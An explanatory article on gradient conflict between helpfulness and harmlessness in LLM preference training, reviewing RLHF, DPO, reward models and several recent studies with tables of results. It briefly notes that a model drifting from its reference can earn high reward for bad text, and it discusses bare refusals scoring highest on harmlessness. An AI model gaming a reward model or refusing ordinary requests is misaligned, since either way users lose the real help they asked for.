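# Gradient conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in preference training

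## What does it mean for helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict during training?

Preference training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, using judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers usually judge responses on at least helpfulness, which is how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness, which is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. Training for both goals adjusts the same parameters (the numbers inside the network), so an adjustment that improves one can partly undo the other. Gradient conflict occurs when the adjustments for two goals point in opposing directions. The term comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Many of the experiments on language models use small open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers often train these with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which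 freezes the original weights and changes only a small set of added parameters.

Suppose a user asks how to make a phishing website sophisticated enough to collect personal data. A model can refuse outright, refuse but offer help with a related legitimate task, such as building a website that collects user data ethically, or explain how to build the phishing site. Someone who rates only helpfulness will probably rank the explanation first and the outright refusal last, while someone who rates only harmlessness will rank the explanation last and often put the outright refusal first, because it contains almost nothing to object to.

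Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, scored responses in such cases with two public networks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A higher score means a more helpful or more harmless response. The phishing responses below come from versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The responses to a request for a senator's home address, where one model did comply, come from versions of Gemma-3-4B.

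| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing site | Refusal with a legal warning | −5.06 | 18.50 |
| Phishing site | Refusal plus a legitimate alternative | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| Home address | Refusal | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Home address | Supplies a purported address | 9.63 | −30.25 |

The scores have no natural unit, and no one has set how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth, but the sizes of the changes are still informative. Offering an alternative gained about 17 points of helpfulness and lost 6 of harmlessness, while handing over the address gained 10 and lost 45. The refusal ranked highest on harmlessness, but a different bare refusal of the phishing request scored only 11.44, below the safe alternative.

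Developers can also choose to rate refusals lower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to give the top rank to a "hostage negotiator" model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. The training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explicitly rewards this kind of indirect help and penalises unsafe output according to its severity.

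### From preferences to a loss

Training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$ and two responses, with a label for which response is better on a stated criterion. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs in separate conversations, so each pair is labeled on only one criterion. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank the same two responses twice, once on each criterion. For a question about how to become a serial killer, they would expect the well-structured answer to win on helpfulness and the refusal to win on harmlessness.

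A reward model is a network that learns from such pairs to give any response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference in score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over the pairs. Since only differences enter, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Dai and colleagues needed a meaningful zero for harm, so they trained a cost model, in which a higher score means a more harmful response, and added a term to the loss that places zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe. (The harmlessness scores in the table above are the negated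 output of such a cost model.)

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates responses, and training raises their scores. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

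where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and a model that strays too far can collect high scores for bad text. How much the penalty does in practice varies. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped it.

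Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible policy for the penalised objective has a closed form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and renormalises. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels once Bradley-Terry takes a difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models. Write $u(y)$ for the log ratio above, with its factor $\beta$, computed for the model in training. The loss is then

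$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = u(y_w) - u(y_l).$$

The reward margin $m$ measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen response than the reference model does. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with a weight $\sigma(-m)$ that is large while the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows.

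A model can have a positive margin and still favour the rejected response. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response twenty times as likely as the chosen one, and training reduces this to three times, the margin is positive even though the rejected response is still more likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses this gap to argue that DPO and RLHF agree only under a condition on the reference model. The gap also matters when interpreting experiments that report margins without generating any responses from the model.

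*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss, so two criteria produce two objectives. The simplest way to combine the losses is fixed weighting, also called linear scalarisation, which adds them with weights that stay the same throughout training.

### What a step for one goal does to the other

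Let $J_A(\theta)$ measure how well the model does on objective $A$, with higher values better. It could be the expected reward in RLHF or the negative of a DPO loss. The gradient $g_A = \nabla J_A(\theta)$ has one entry per parameter and points in the direction where a small step improves $A$ fastest. Most papers minimise losses, so their gradients have the opposite sign, but flipping the sign of both gradients leaves everything below unchanged.

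Now take a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the other objective, $B$. A Taylor expansion of $J_A$ around the current parameters gives

$$J_A(\theta + \eta\, g_B) = J_A(\theta) + \eta\, \langle g_A, g_B\rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

To first order, then, the step changes $A$ by the step size $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. Training on $B$ improves $A$ if the inner product is positive, makes it worse if the inner product is negative, and leaves it unchanged to first order if the inner product is zero. Because the inner product is symmetric, a step along $g_A$ with the same $\eta$ changes $B$ by the same amount.

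Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine similarity,

$$\cos\phi = \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|},$$

which runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (orthogonal) to +1 (aligned). Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when this number is below zero, and later work on preference training has largely kept their definition.

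The rule is less exact in real training for two reasons. First, the $\eta^2$ term, which depends on the curvature of $J_A$, can outweigh the first-order term when the step is long or the curvature is high. Second, common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each coordinate and use momentum from earlier steps, so the parameters do not move exactly along $g_B$. The rule still holds with $g_B$ replaced by the actual update direction $d$, but the cosine between the two raw gradients is then only a guide to how the update affected $J_A$.

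### A step in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the direction of fastest improvement is $(2, 0)$ for helpfulness and $(-3, 4)$ for harmlessness. The inner product is $2 \times (-3) + 0 \times 4 = -6$ and the lengths are 2 and 5, so the cosine is $-6/10 = -0.6$. Because the cosine is negative, the gradients conflict.

A step of size $\eta$ along the harmlessness gradient improves harmlessness by $25\eta$ and reduces helpfulness by $6\eta$. A step of the same size along the helpfulness gradient improves helpfulness by $4\eta$ and reduces harmlessness by $6\eta$. The two losses are equal because the dot product is symmetric, but they differ greatly relative to the gains: one harmlessness step undoes one and a half helpfulness steps, while one helpfulness step undoes about a quarter of a harmlessness step.

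Training on an equally weighted sum of the two objectives adds their gradients, which gives $(-1, 4)$. A step in this direction changes helpfulness by $-2\eta$ and harmlessness by $+19\eta$. Helpfulness gets worse even though its gradient is part of the sum, because the harmlessness gradient is longer and outweighs it. In general, the plain sum hurts helpfulness whenever the cosine between the gradients is below minus the ratio of the helpfulness gradient's length to the harmlessness gradient's length. Here that threshold is $-2/5 = -0.4$.

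Whether both objectives improve depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If the harmlessness gradient had the same direction but length 2, it would be $(-1.2, 1.6)$. The sum would then be $(0.8, 1.6)$, and both objectives would gain $1.6\eta$, even though the cosine would still be −0.6.

Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", because the summed step still improves the summed objective. In the original example, the total rises by $17\eta$. They expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature. When curvature is high, the first-order estimate overstates the gain on the dominant objective and understates the loss on the other.

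In the example, a step along $(1, 2)$ would have been better, since it improves helpfulness by $2\eta$ and harmlessness by $5\eta$. Several methods change the update to look for directions that improve both.

### When no step helps both

Whether such a direction exists depends on how far training has progressed. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the outcomes of all Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes these outcomes as the trade-offs "from which no objective can be improved without sacrificing another".

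It is infeasible to compare a large network with every other possible setting of its parameters, so optimisation methods aim for a local condition. Chen and colleagues define a Pareto-critical point as one where no direction improves all objectives to first order. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights, equals zero. In unconstrained training, every Pareto-optimal point meets this condition, but a point can meet it without being Pareto optimal, just as a zero gradient doesn't guarantee an optimum when there is only one objective.

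With two objectives, the weighted average in the test can be zero only if one gradient is already zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, with cosine −1. If the cosine is above −1, scaling both gradients to length one and adding them gives a direction whose inner product with each scaled gradient is $1 + \cos\phi$. This is positive, so a small enough step in that direction improves both objectives. In the worked example, the scaled gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and their sum points along $(1, 2)$, the better step found above.

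A model whose gradients have a cosine of −0.6 may therefore still have plenty of room to improve on both objectives. On the Pareto front, if neither objective is at its own maximum, the gradients must have cosine −1, so successful training ends with them exactly opposed. A strongly negative cosine can't be treated as a sign of failure without knowing how far the model is from the front.

### Outcomes, gradients and labels

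Papers on this subject use "conflict" to describe three different things. A trade-off in outcomes occurs when one trained model scores better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness than another. A gradient conflict occurs at one setting of the parameters, on one batch of data. A label disagreement occurs within a single pair of responses, when one wins on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. People often infer one of these from another, and the inference is often wrong.

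On a single pair, the labels determine whether the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness point in the same or opposite directions. Vu and colleagues write the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair as $(q - Y)\,\nabla s$. Here $s$ is the margin in favour of the first response, $q = \sigma(s)$ is the corresponding probability, and $Y$ is 1 if the label favours that response and 0 if it does not. The vector $\nabla s$ is the same for both criteria. If the labels disagree, one criterion multiplies it by the negative number $q - 1$ and the other by the positive number $q$, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

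Training averages over many pairs, though, and the average can look quite different. As an idealised case, suppose that training has just begun, so that $q = 1/2$ everywhere, and that the vectors $\nabla s$ for different pairs are orthogonal and equally long. If the labels disagree on a fraction $p$ of the pairs, the cosine between the two batch gradients is $1 - 2p$. With disagreement on 30% of the pairs it is +0.4, and there is no gradient conflict at the level of the batch. Vu and colleagues found disagreement on 50 to 60% of the pairs that their method selected from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with both kinds of label. On the idealised formula that gives a cosine between 0 and −0.2. (Their selection rule tends to pick pairs with disagreement, so the share in the full pool may well be lower.)

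Gradients can also conflict when the labels are consistent. For example, one preference pair might favour a full answer to a question about killing a stuck computer process, while another favours refusing a question about killing a neighbour. Both labels are sensible, but the two pairs may push the same parameters, those that set how likely the model is to open with a refusal, in opposite directions.

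A trade-off in outcomes can appear without flipped labels or opposing gradients. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on the helpfulness pairs of Bai and colleagues' public dataset and then on its harmlessness pairs. The second stage cut the helpfulness margin by 69%, yet they found no pairs with flipped labels, and the gradients of the two objectives were close to orthogonal. This is consistent with the first-order rule, which covers only one small step. Training takes many steps through a curved loss landscape, with an optimiser that rescales each one. Bhandari and colleagues point to drift and indirect movement of the parameters as possible explanations. They call their evidence suggestive because they measured only the LoRA parameters.

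Total displacement is another distinct quantity. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares two vectors of weight differences, one for each criterion, and finds a moderate positive cosine between them. Mild trade-offs remained when the researchers varied how much of each vector they added to the model. A positive cosine between weight differences therefore doesn't prove that the gradients agreed during training or rule out trade-offs in the resulting model's behavior.

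Gradients can also conflict at many steps without producing a worse model. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients over each epoch of training and found that their presence or absence did not correlate well with performance. The paper studied multi-task learning in general, so it doesn't establish how strongly conflict and performance are related in preference training.

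A model can improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness even when the two labels disagree on some training pairs. With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, Vu and colleagues' method improved both, while two other ways of choosing pairs raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness. All three methods combined the gradients in the same way. When Vu and colleagues excluded the pairs with disagreement, average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset that they tried.

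Part of the explanation may be that a binary label doesn't show the size of the disagreement. The same two opposite labels can apply to a refusal paired with a safe alternative, a refusal paired with a stolen address, or two nearly identical refusals. In one of Vu and colleagues' examples, two responses to the home-address request ended in the same sentence. One scored 0.25 points higher on helpfulness and the other scored 2.69 points higher on harmlessness, and their definition treats this the same as any other conflict.

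## Does the conflict lie in the goals, the prompts or the data?

Researchers disagree about why helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict and how much damage the conflict does. Some think the goals themselves conflict, because one network has to learn both the compliance that helpfulness rewards and the restraint that harmlessness rewards. Others attribute the conflict to prompts that leave no room for a response that is both safe and useful. A third explanation is that datasets contain many pairs in which the response that is better on one criterion is worse on the other. The cause affects what a developer should change, since rewriting prompts or filtering pairs will achieve little if the goals conflict regardless of the data.

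### Opposed goals

Bai and colleagues tested this tension on reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. They varied the training data from entirely helpfulness comparisons to entirely harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%. They kept the total at 42,000, the number of harmlessness comparisons they had, so that only the mixture changed. They checked how often each reward model ranked held-out pairs the way crowdworkers had. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other kind.

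A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to harmlessness would get about half of the harmlessness pairs right. A model that scores far below half has learned something relevant but uses it to prefer the wrong answer. For example, a model that gives high scores to detailed compliance will tend to rank the harmful answer first when a crowdworker has tried to provoke one. Training one model on two kinds of comparisons doesn't always hurt its performance. When Bai and colleagues mixed their data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

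Still, the two test sets contain different prompts, and a reward model can do well on both by rewarding compliance with ordinary requests and refusal of harmful ones. If it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, little conflict remains. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may do roughly this, classifying the conversation before scoring it. The effect of model size fits their suggestion. Larger models' average accuracy stayed nearly flat across a wide range of data mixtures, while small models' accuracy had a distinct peak in the middle. Larger models were also less sensitive to the relative weight of the two losses, and it was easier to separate harmlessness prompts from helpfulness prompts using only their internal activations.

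Bai and colleagues' data collection may have widened the gap. At each turn, crowdworkers picked the better response on the helpfulness task and the more harmful one on the harmlessness task, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve while the harmlessness conversations got worse. The two datasets therefore differ in the kind of conversation they contain as well as in the criterion. Safe RLHF avoids this problem by having annotators rank the same pair of responses on both criteria.

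### Inside the reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside the network. They started with six small pretrained models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters). From each, they trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model on the public version of Bai and colleagues' data, with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. They updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA.

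The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on some of the benchmark tasks. In each task, the reward model has to give the correct response the higher score.

| Task | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Answer safe requests that sound alarming (XSTest) | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
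| Follow instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| Reject a plausible answer to a similar but different question (LLMBar Neighbor) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

The single-goal models are nearly useless on the other goal, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The mixed models do much better overall. On a plain average over all the helpfulness tasks, they come within about one point of the helpful-only models, but on the harmlessness tasks they fall about ten points short of the harmless-only ones.

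Tanwar and Atanasova also took the items that at least one single-goal model got right and measured what share of them the mixed model got right. This retention score averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. These low scores probably make mixing look more harmful than it is. On several tasks, the accuracies of the two single-goal models add up to nearly 100%, as they would if one model always scored the refusal higher and the other always scored the answer higher. In that case, one or the other would be right on every item, although neither could judge when a refusal is appropriate.

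The same caution applies to the last row of the table. Tanwar and Atanasova take this result as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. But the training may only have taught the model to give lower scores to eager compliance, which happens to be correct on a test designed to penalise superficially good answers.

Model size also mattered, at least in one of the two families. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the mixed SmolLM2 models trailed both single-goal models by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, about 4 at 360 million and about 1 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and results for the largest of them varied widely between seeds.

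To find the neurons behind each goal, Tanwar and Atanasova ran each single-goal model on its own kind of data, averaged each neuron's activation and kept the 10% with the highest averages. They then set those neurons to zero. In the harmless-only models, accuracy fell 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful-only models, it fell 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the neurons promote one goal and hinder the other.

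A simpler explanation fits most of these numbers. Removing the neurons also moved all the scores closer to zero, which should make the choice between two responses more random and so bring accuracy closer to 50%, whether it started above or below. The harmless-only models' accuracy fell from 96% to 72% on refusing dangerous requests and rose from 6% to 33% on answering safe ones. If the models had simply become worse at telling responses apart, both changes would occur without any neuron suppressing the opposite goal.

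The evidence on shared neurons is stronger. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets shared about 50% of their combined neurons, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

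Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations from each single-goal model into the mixed model to see whether the two interventions changed accuracy in the same direction. Their agreement score runs from +1 (always the same direction) to −1 (always opposite). On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to draw much from. Choosing neurons by average activation may also pick up ones that respond strongly to any text. These neurons would overlap and matter for every task whether or not the goals conflict.

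The study therefore gives some evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons in reward models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. It measures agreement with fixed benchmark labels and does not train a language model on the resulting rewards, so it does not show how much this competition would affect a model's responses.

### What a prompt allows

A reward model can only rank the responses it receives. If none of the responses to a prompt is both safe and useful, even a perfect ranking can't supply one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that this is the fundamental cause of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

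In one experiment, researchers sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each of a set of safety prompts from SafeRLHF data and ordinary requests from HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset. A language model rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the classifier Llama Guard labelled it safe or unsafe. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of responses received the lowest helpfulness rating, and sampling more responses did not improve the distribution of ratings. On the ordinary requests, the share of responses rated 4 or 5 changed by less than 2%.

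The stable distributions are weak evidence by themselves, because 64 responses sampled from a model have the same expected proportions as 16, whatever the prompt. A larger sample can only raise the quality of the best response in it, so the more relevant test is whether training on the best responses helps.

Huang and colleagues ran this test with DPO on a version of Llama-3. From each set of samples, they used the safe response with the highest reward score as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring unsafe response as the rejected one, or the lowest-scoring safe response if none was unsafe. They measured harmlessness as the share of safe responses to the harmful instructions in AdvBench, and helpfulness as the win rate against the starting model on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. Training on both kinds of prompt at once gave harmless rates above 99% at all three sample sizes,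 but the win rates stayed at 53 to 54%, compared with 68% for DPO on helpfulness data alone.

Their remedy, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), changes the prompts. It starts from prompts on which the model's average helpfulness reward is below a threshold. A language model then writes several versions of each one, merging it with a request with a complementary intent. For instance, a request for a phishing site might become a request for staff training on phishing that also asks for a working fake login page. A response can then earn a high helpfulness score on the legitimate part and still decline the rest.

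The model being trained samples responses to each version of the prompt. Huang and colleagues keep a version only if some of its responses meet the safety requirement and others fail it. From the remaining versions, they choose the one with the largest difference in helpfulness reward between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and use those two responses as the preference pair.

MORA replaces the pure safety data with 5,856 of these new examples. Training Llama-3 on both goals at once gave a harmless rate of 96.5% and a win rate of 79.1%, compared with 94.0% and 70.1% for the strongest alternative. The paper reports an average of 86.67 and a gain of 4.6 points, but the two scores average 87.8. In a longer sequence of stages that also included truthfulness and took its helpfulness data from the UltraFeedback dataset, MORA reached 99.7% and 76.6%, compared with 87.3% and 71.6%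 for the best competing method.

These gains are large, but either the rewritten prompts or MORA's pairing rule could account for them. The pairing rule removes label disagreement, because the chosen response wins on both criteria when the best safe response is more helpful than the worst unsafe one. The tests also measure helpfulness only on ordinary instructions and harmlessness only on harmful ones, so they can't show whether the model became more helpful on safety prompts, which is where Huang and colleagues located the ceiling.

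A prompt may allow a better response even when the sampled ones score low. For example, the refusal of the phishing request that offered a legitimate alternative scored well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The best score that sampling finds depends on the model as well as the prompt, so training a model to offer such alternatives could raise it.

### Which pairs enter training

In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) emphasize the choice of preference pairs. They call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response has a higher reward than the rejected one on every objective. Pairs in datasets built for one goal often fail this test. In 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs, the more helpful response is not the more harmless one.

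The case for consistent pairs follows from the DPO gradient. When two criteria prefer the same response in a pair, their gradients on that pair are identical, and when they prefer different responses, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. To first order, a training step that improves the first objective on the pair therefore also improves the second if the criteria agree and worsens it if they disagree. This argument applies only to the pair used for the step. The effect on any other prompt depends on how its gradient aligns with that pair's gradient, which the pair's labels don't determine.

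Xu and colleagues prove a related result for two existing methods, MODPO and SPO, which add the second objective to the DPO loss as a difference in reward. The direction of the update on each pair stays the same, and only its weight changes. If $m$ is the reward margin on the pair, $\Delta r_2$ is the chosen response's lead on the second reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two objectives, the weight on the pair becomes

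$$\sigma\!\left(-m + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,\Delta r_2\right).$$

With $m = 0$ and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a lead of 9 points raises this from 0.50 to 0.73, and a deficit of 9 points lowers it to 0.27. The second objective can therefore weaken the push from an inconsistent pair but can't reverse it, so Xu and colleagues argue that adjusting the loss can't replace choosing better pairs.

They tested the criterion on a Llama-3 model that they had trained first for harmlessness and then on helpfulness data, using LoRA. Llama Guard judged the responses to AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged those to AlpacaEval.

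| Helpfulness data in the second stage | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| All original pairs | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |
| Newly generated consistent pairs | 84.4 | 71.1 |

(The appendix to the paper names HelpSteer2 as the source of the filtered pairs, but the result for all original pairs matches the UltraFeedback run.)

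Filtering preserved harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that filtering removed useful information. Training on only the inconsistent pairs, which the filter removed, produced the highest win rate in the table, so those pairs contained much of what the model could learn about helpfulness.

To recover some of it, Xu and colleagues generated new pairs. They sampled eight more responses to each prompt, scored these and the two originals, and kept the pairs in which one response beat the other on both rewards. From these they picked the pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. To score the responses, they trained a separate model on each goal with DPO and used its log ratio to its reference model as the reward. A separately trained reward model also worked.

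The paper reports an average improvement of 13.37%, measured in percentage points. The mean of the two scores rose from 64.41 with the original UltraFeedback pairs to 77.78 with the generated ones. All of this gain came from harmlessness, which rose by 28 points, while the win rate fell by about one. On HelpSteer2 both scores improved, and their mean rose by 7.8 points. The original pairs are also a weak baseline. Simply merging the harmlessness and helpfulness datasets gave a mean of 70.13 on UltraFeedback, 7.65 points below the generated pairs.

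The generated pairs did not remove the trade-off either. In every pair, the preferred response had the higher harmlessness reward, yet the harmless rate still fell from 90.4% to 84.4% during the second stage. On HelpSteer2, dropping the consistency requirement raised the win rate from 62.9% to 69.6% and cut the harmless rate from 84.2% to 70.0%. The requirement improved the trade-off but still reduced helpfulness somewhat.

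### Informative and uninformative conflicts

Vu and colleagues object to treating every disagreement as harmful. Their method chooses which labels to buy, one pair and one criterion at a time, by estimating how informative each label would be. If the model in training gives the first response probability $q$ of being better, and a rater using criterion $k$ would favour it with probability $p_k$, the expected DPO gradient on the pair is proportional to $q - p_k$. A label is informative when this gap is large and the gradient points in a direction that earlier labels for the same criterion have not covered. Another label adds little if the model's preference already matches the rater's, or if the model has been trained on many similar pairs.

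On a pair where the criteria disagree, the model can't match both of them. Whatever the value of $q$, the larger of the two gaps is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_{\text{help}} - p_{\text{harm}}\big|.$$

If the reward scores are read as Bradley-Terry scores, the bare refusal and the safe alternative in the phishing table give probabilities near 0 and 1, so the minimum gap is about 0.5, the largest possible. The two nearly identical answers to the home-address request, which have small, opposite leads of 0.25 and 2.69 points, give a minimum gap of about 0.25. The first pair is therefore guaranteed to leave a larger error for training to act on.

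A large expected update is not necessarily useful, though. The gap on a conflicting pair never closes for both criteria, so a rule based on the gap alone would keep selecting pairs whose disagreement training can't settle. The requirement for new directions limits this. The method may also request only one of a pair's two labels, in which case the model trains on only one side of the disagreement.

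The evidence that conflicts help is that average reward fell when Vu and colleagues excluded them. It fell most on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and less on datasets with four or five criteria. Each run collected 300 labels in each of six rounds, and the version without conflicts replaced them with other pairs, so a smaller number of labels can't explain the result. However, the reward models that supplied the labels also graded the trained models. Excluding conflicts may have made the trained models worse in people's judgment, or it may only have made it harder for them to learn the quirks of those reward models. Vu and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge in their main comparison, but they report the exclusion test only in average reward.

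Differences in training help reconcile this result with Xu and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues trained in stages, so an inconsistent pair in the second stage carried only its helpfulness label, and no harmlessness data was present to oppose it. Vu and colleagues trained on both criteria in every round, with an update rule designed for conflicting gradients, so a pair that damages Xu and colleagues' model can be useful in theirs. The filtering experiment also agrees with the exclusion test, since discarding inconsistent pairs removed most of the helpfulness gain in Xu and colleagues' model.

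### Which explanations are compatible

The three explanations are compatible because they apply to different steps of the same process. The prompt and the model together determine which responses are available, the selection rule determines which of them form a pair, and the two criteria determine whether the labels on that pair agree. Stronger claims that a single step is the root of the problem can't all be true.

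The strong version of the prompt explanation is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' finding that, with eight extra samples, every prompt in the two-goal setting had at least one consistent pair. Because the prompts came from helpfulness data, the finding shows that ordinary requests seldom force a conflict. It doesn't prove that an excellent response existed, since a consistent pair only needs one response that beats another on both criteria. The strong version of the data explanation has to account for why, in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, training on harmlessness cut the helpfulness margin by 69% even though no pairs had flipped labels.

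Conflict between the goals is hardest to avoid on requests such as the one for a senator's home address, where full compliance is itself the harm. No selection of preference pairs can teach a model to both give the address and withhold it. But this conflict explains little of the damage in the experiments with AdvBench and AlpacaEval, because those tests use separate sets of prompts. A model could do well on both by refusing every harmful instruction and answering every ordinary one well. When helpfulness training lowers the harmless rate from 90% to 57%, the model has wrongly generalised from ordinary requests to harmful ones, and better data or a larger model may reduce that error.

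How much conflict a dataset appears to contain also depends on the scorer. In the phishing example, the scorer rated both responses as safe, but the bare refusal scored 6 points higher on harmlessness than the safe alternative, which makes the pair a conflict. A rater who judged only whether each response was safe would have rated them equal on harmlessness and preferred the alternative for its helpfulness, so the same pair would not have counted as a conflict.

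## Do the two gradients really point in opposite directions?

Bhandari and colleagues found nearly orthogonal gradients even when training on a second objective undid some of the progress on the first. But their method also gave nearly orthogonal gradients for two objectives that clearly helped each other, so its results are weak evidence for or against conflict.

### A comparison during DPO training

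Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages, with one objective per stage, and updated only a LoRA adapter. They used four datasets with two objectives each and tried both orders, for a total of eight runs. At intervals during the second stage, they copied the gradient that training had just computed. They then computed another gradient, from a DPO loss for the first objective on a fixed batch of its preference pairs, and took the cosine between the two. Finally, they restored the original gradient so that the measurement didn't affect training. Each run has five to eight readings. (They give the usual interval as 100 steps, but the runs on HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' public dataset, lasted only about 281 steps, so the interval there must have been shorter.)

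The gradient from the fixed batch is a sensible choice for studying lost behaviour. The batch's loss uses the model at the start of the second stage as the reference, so every pair begins with a reward margin of zero and gets the same weight. A step against this gradient therefore raises the batch's average margin fastest, and Bhandari and colleagues used average margin as one of their measures of forgetting.

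The table gives the mean cosine for each run. The last column is a ratio of changes in average margin on held-out pairs: the change in the first objective's margin during the second stage, divided by the gain in the second objective's margin. If the two gradients had equal lengths and training took small steps straight along them, this ratio would roughly equal the cosine.

| Dataset | First objective → second objective | Mean cosine | Change in first margin per point gained on the second |
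|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | −0.004 | −0.28 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | −0.007 | −0.52 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 0.000 | −0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | −0.002 | −0.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | −0.003 | +3.51 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | +0.028 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following → honesty | +0.004 | +1.13 |
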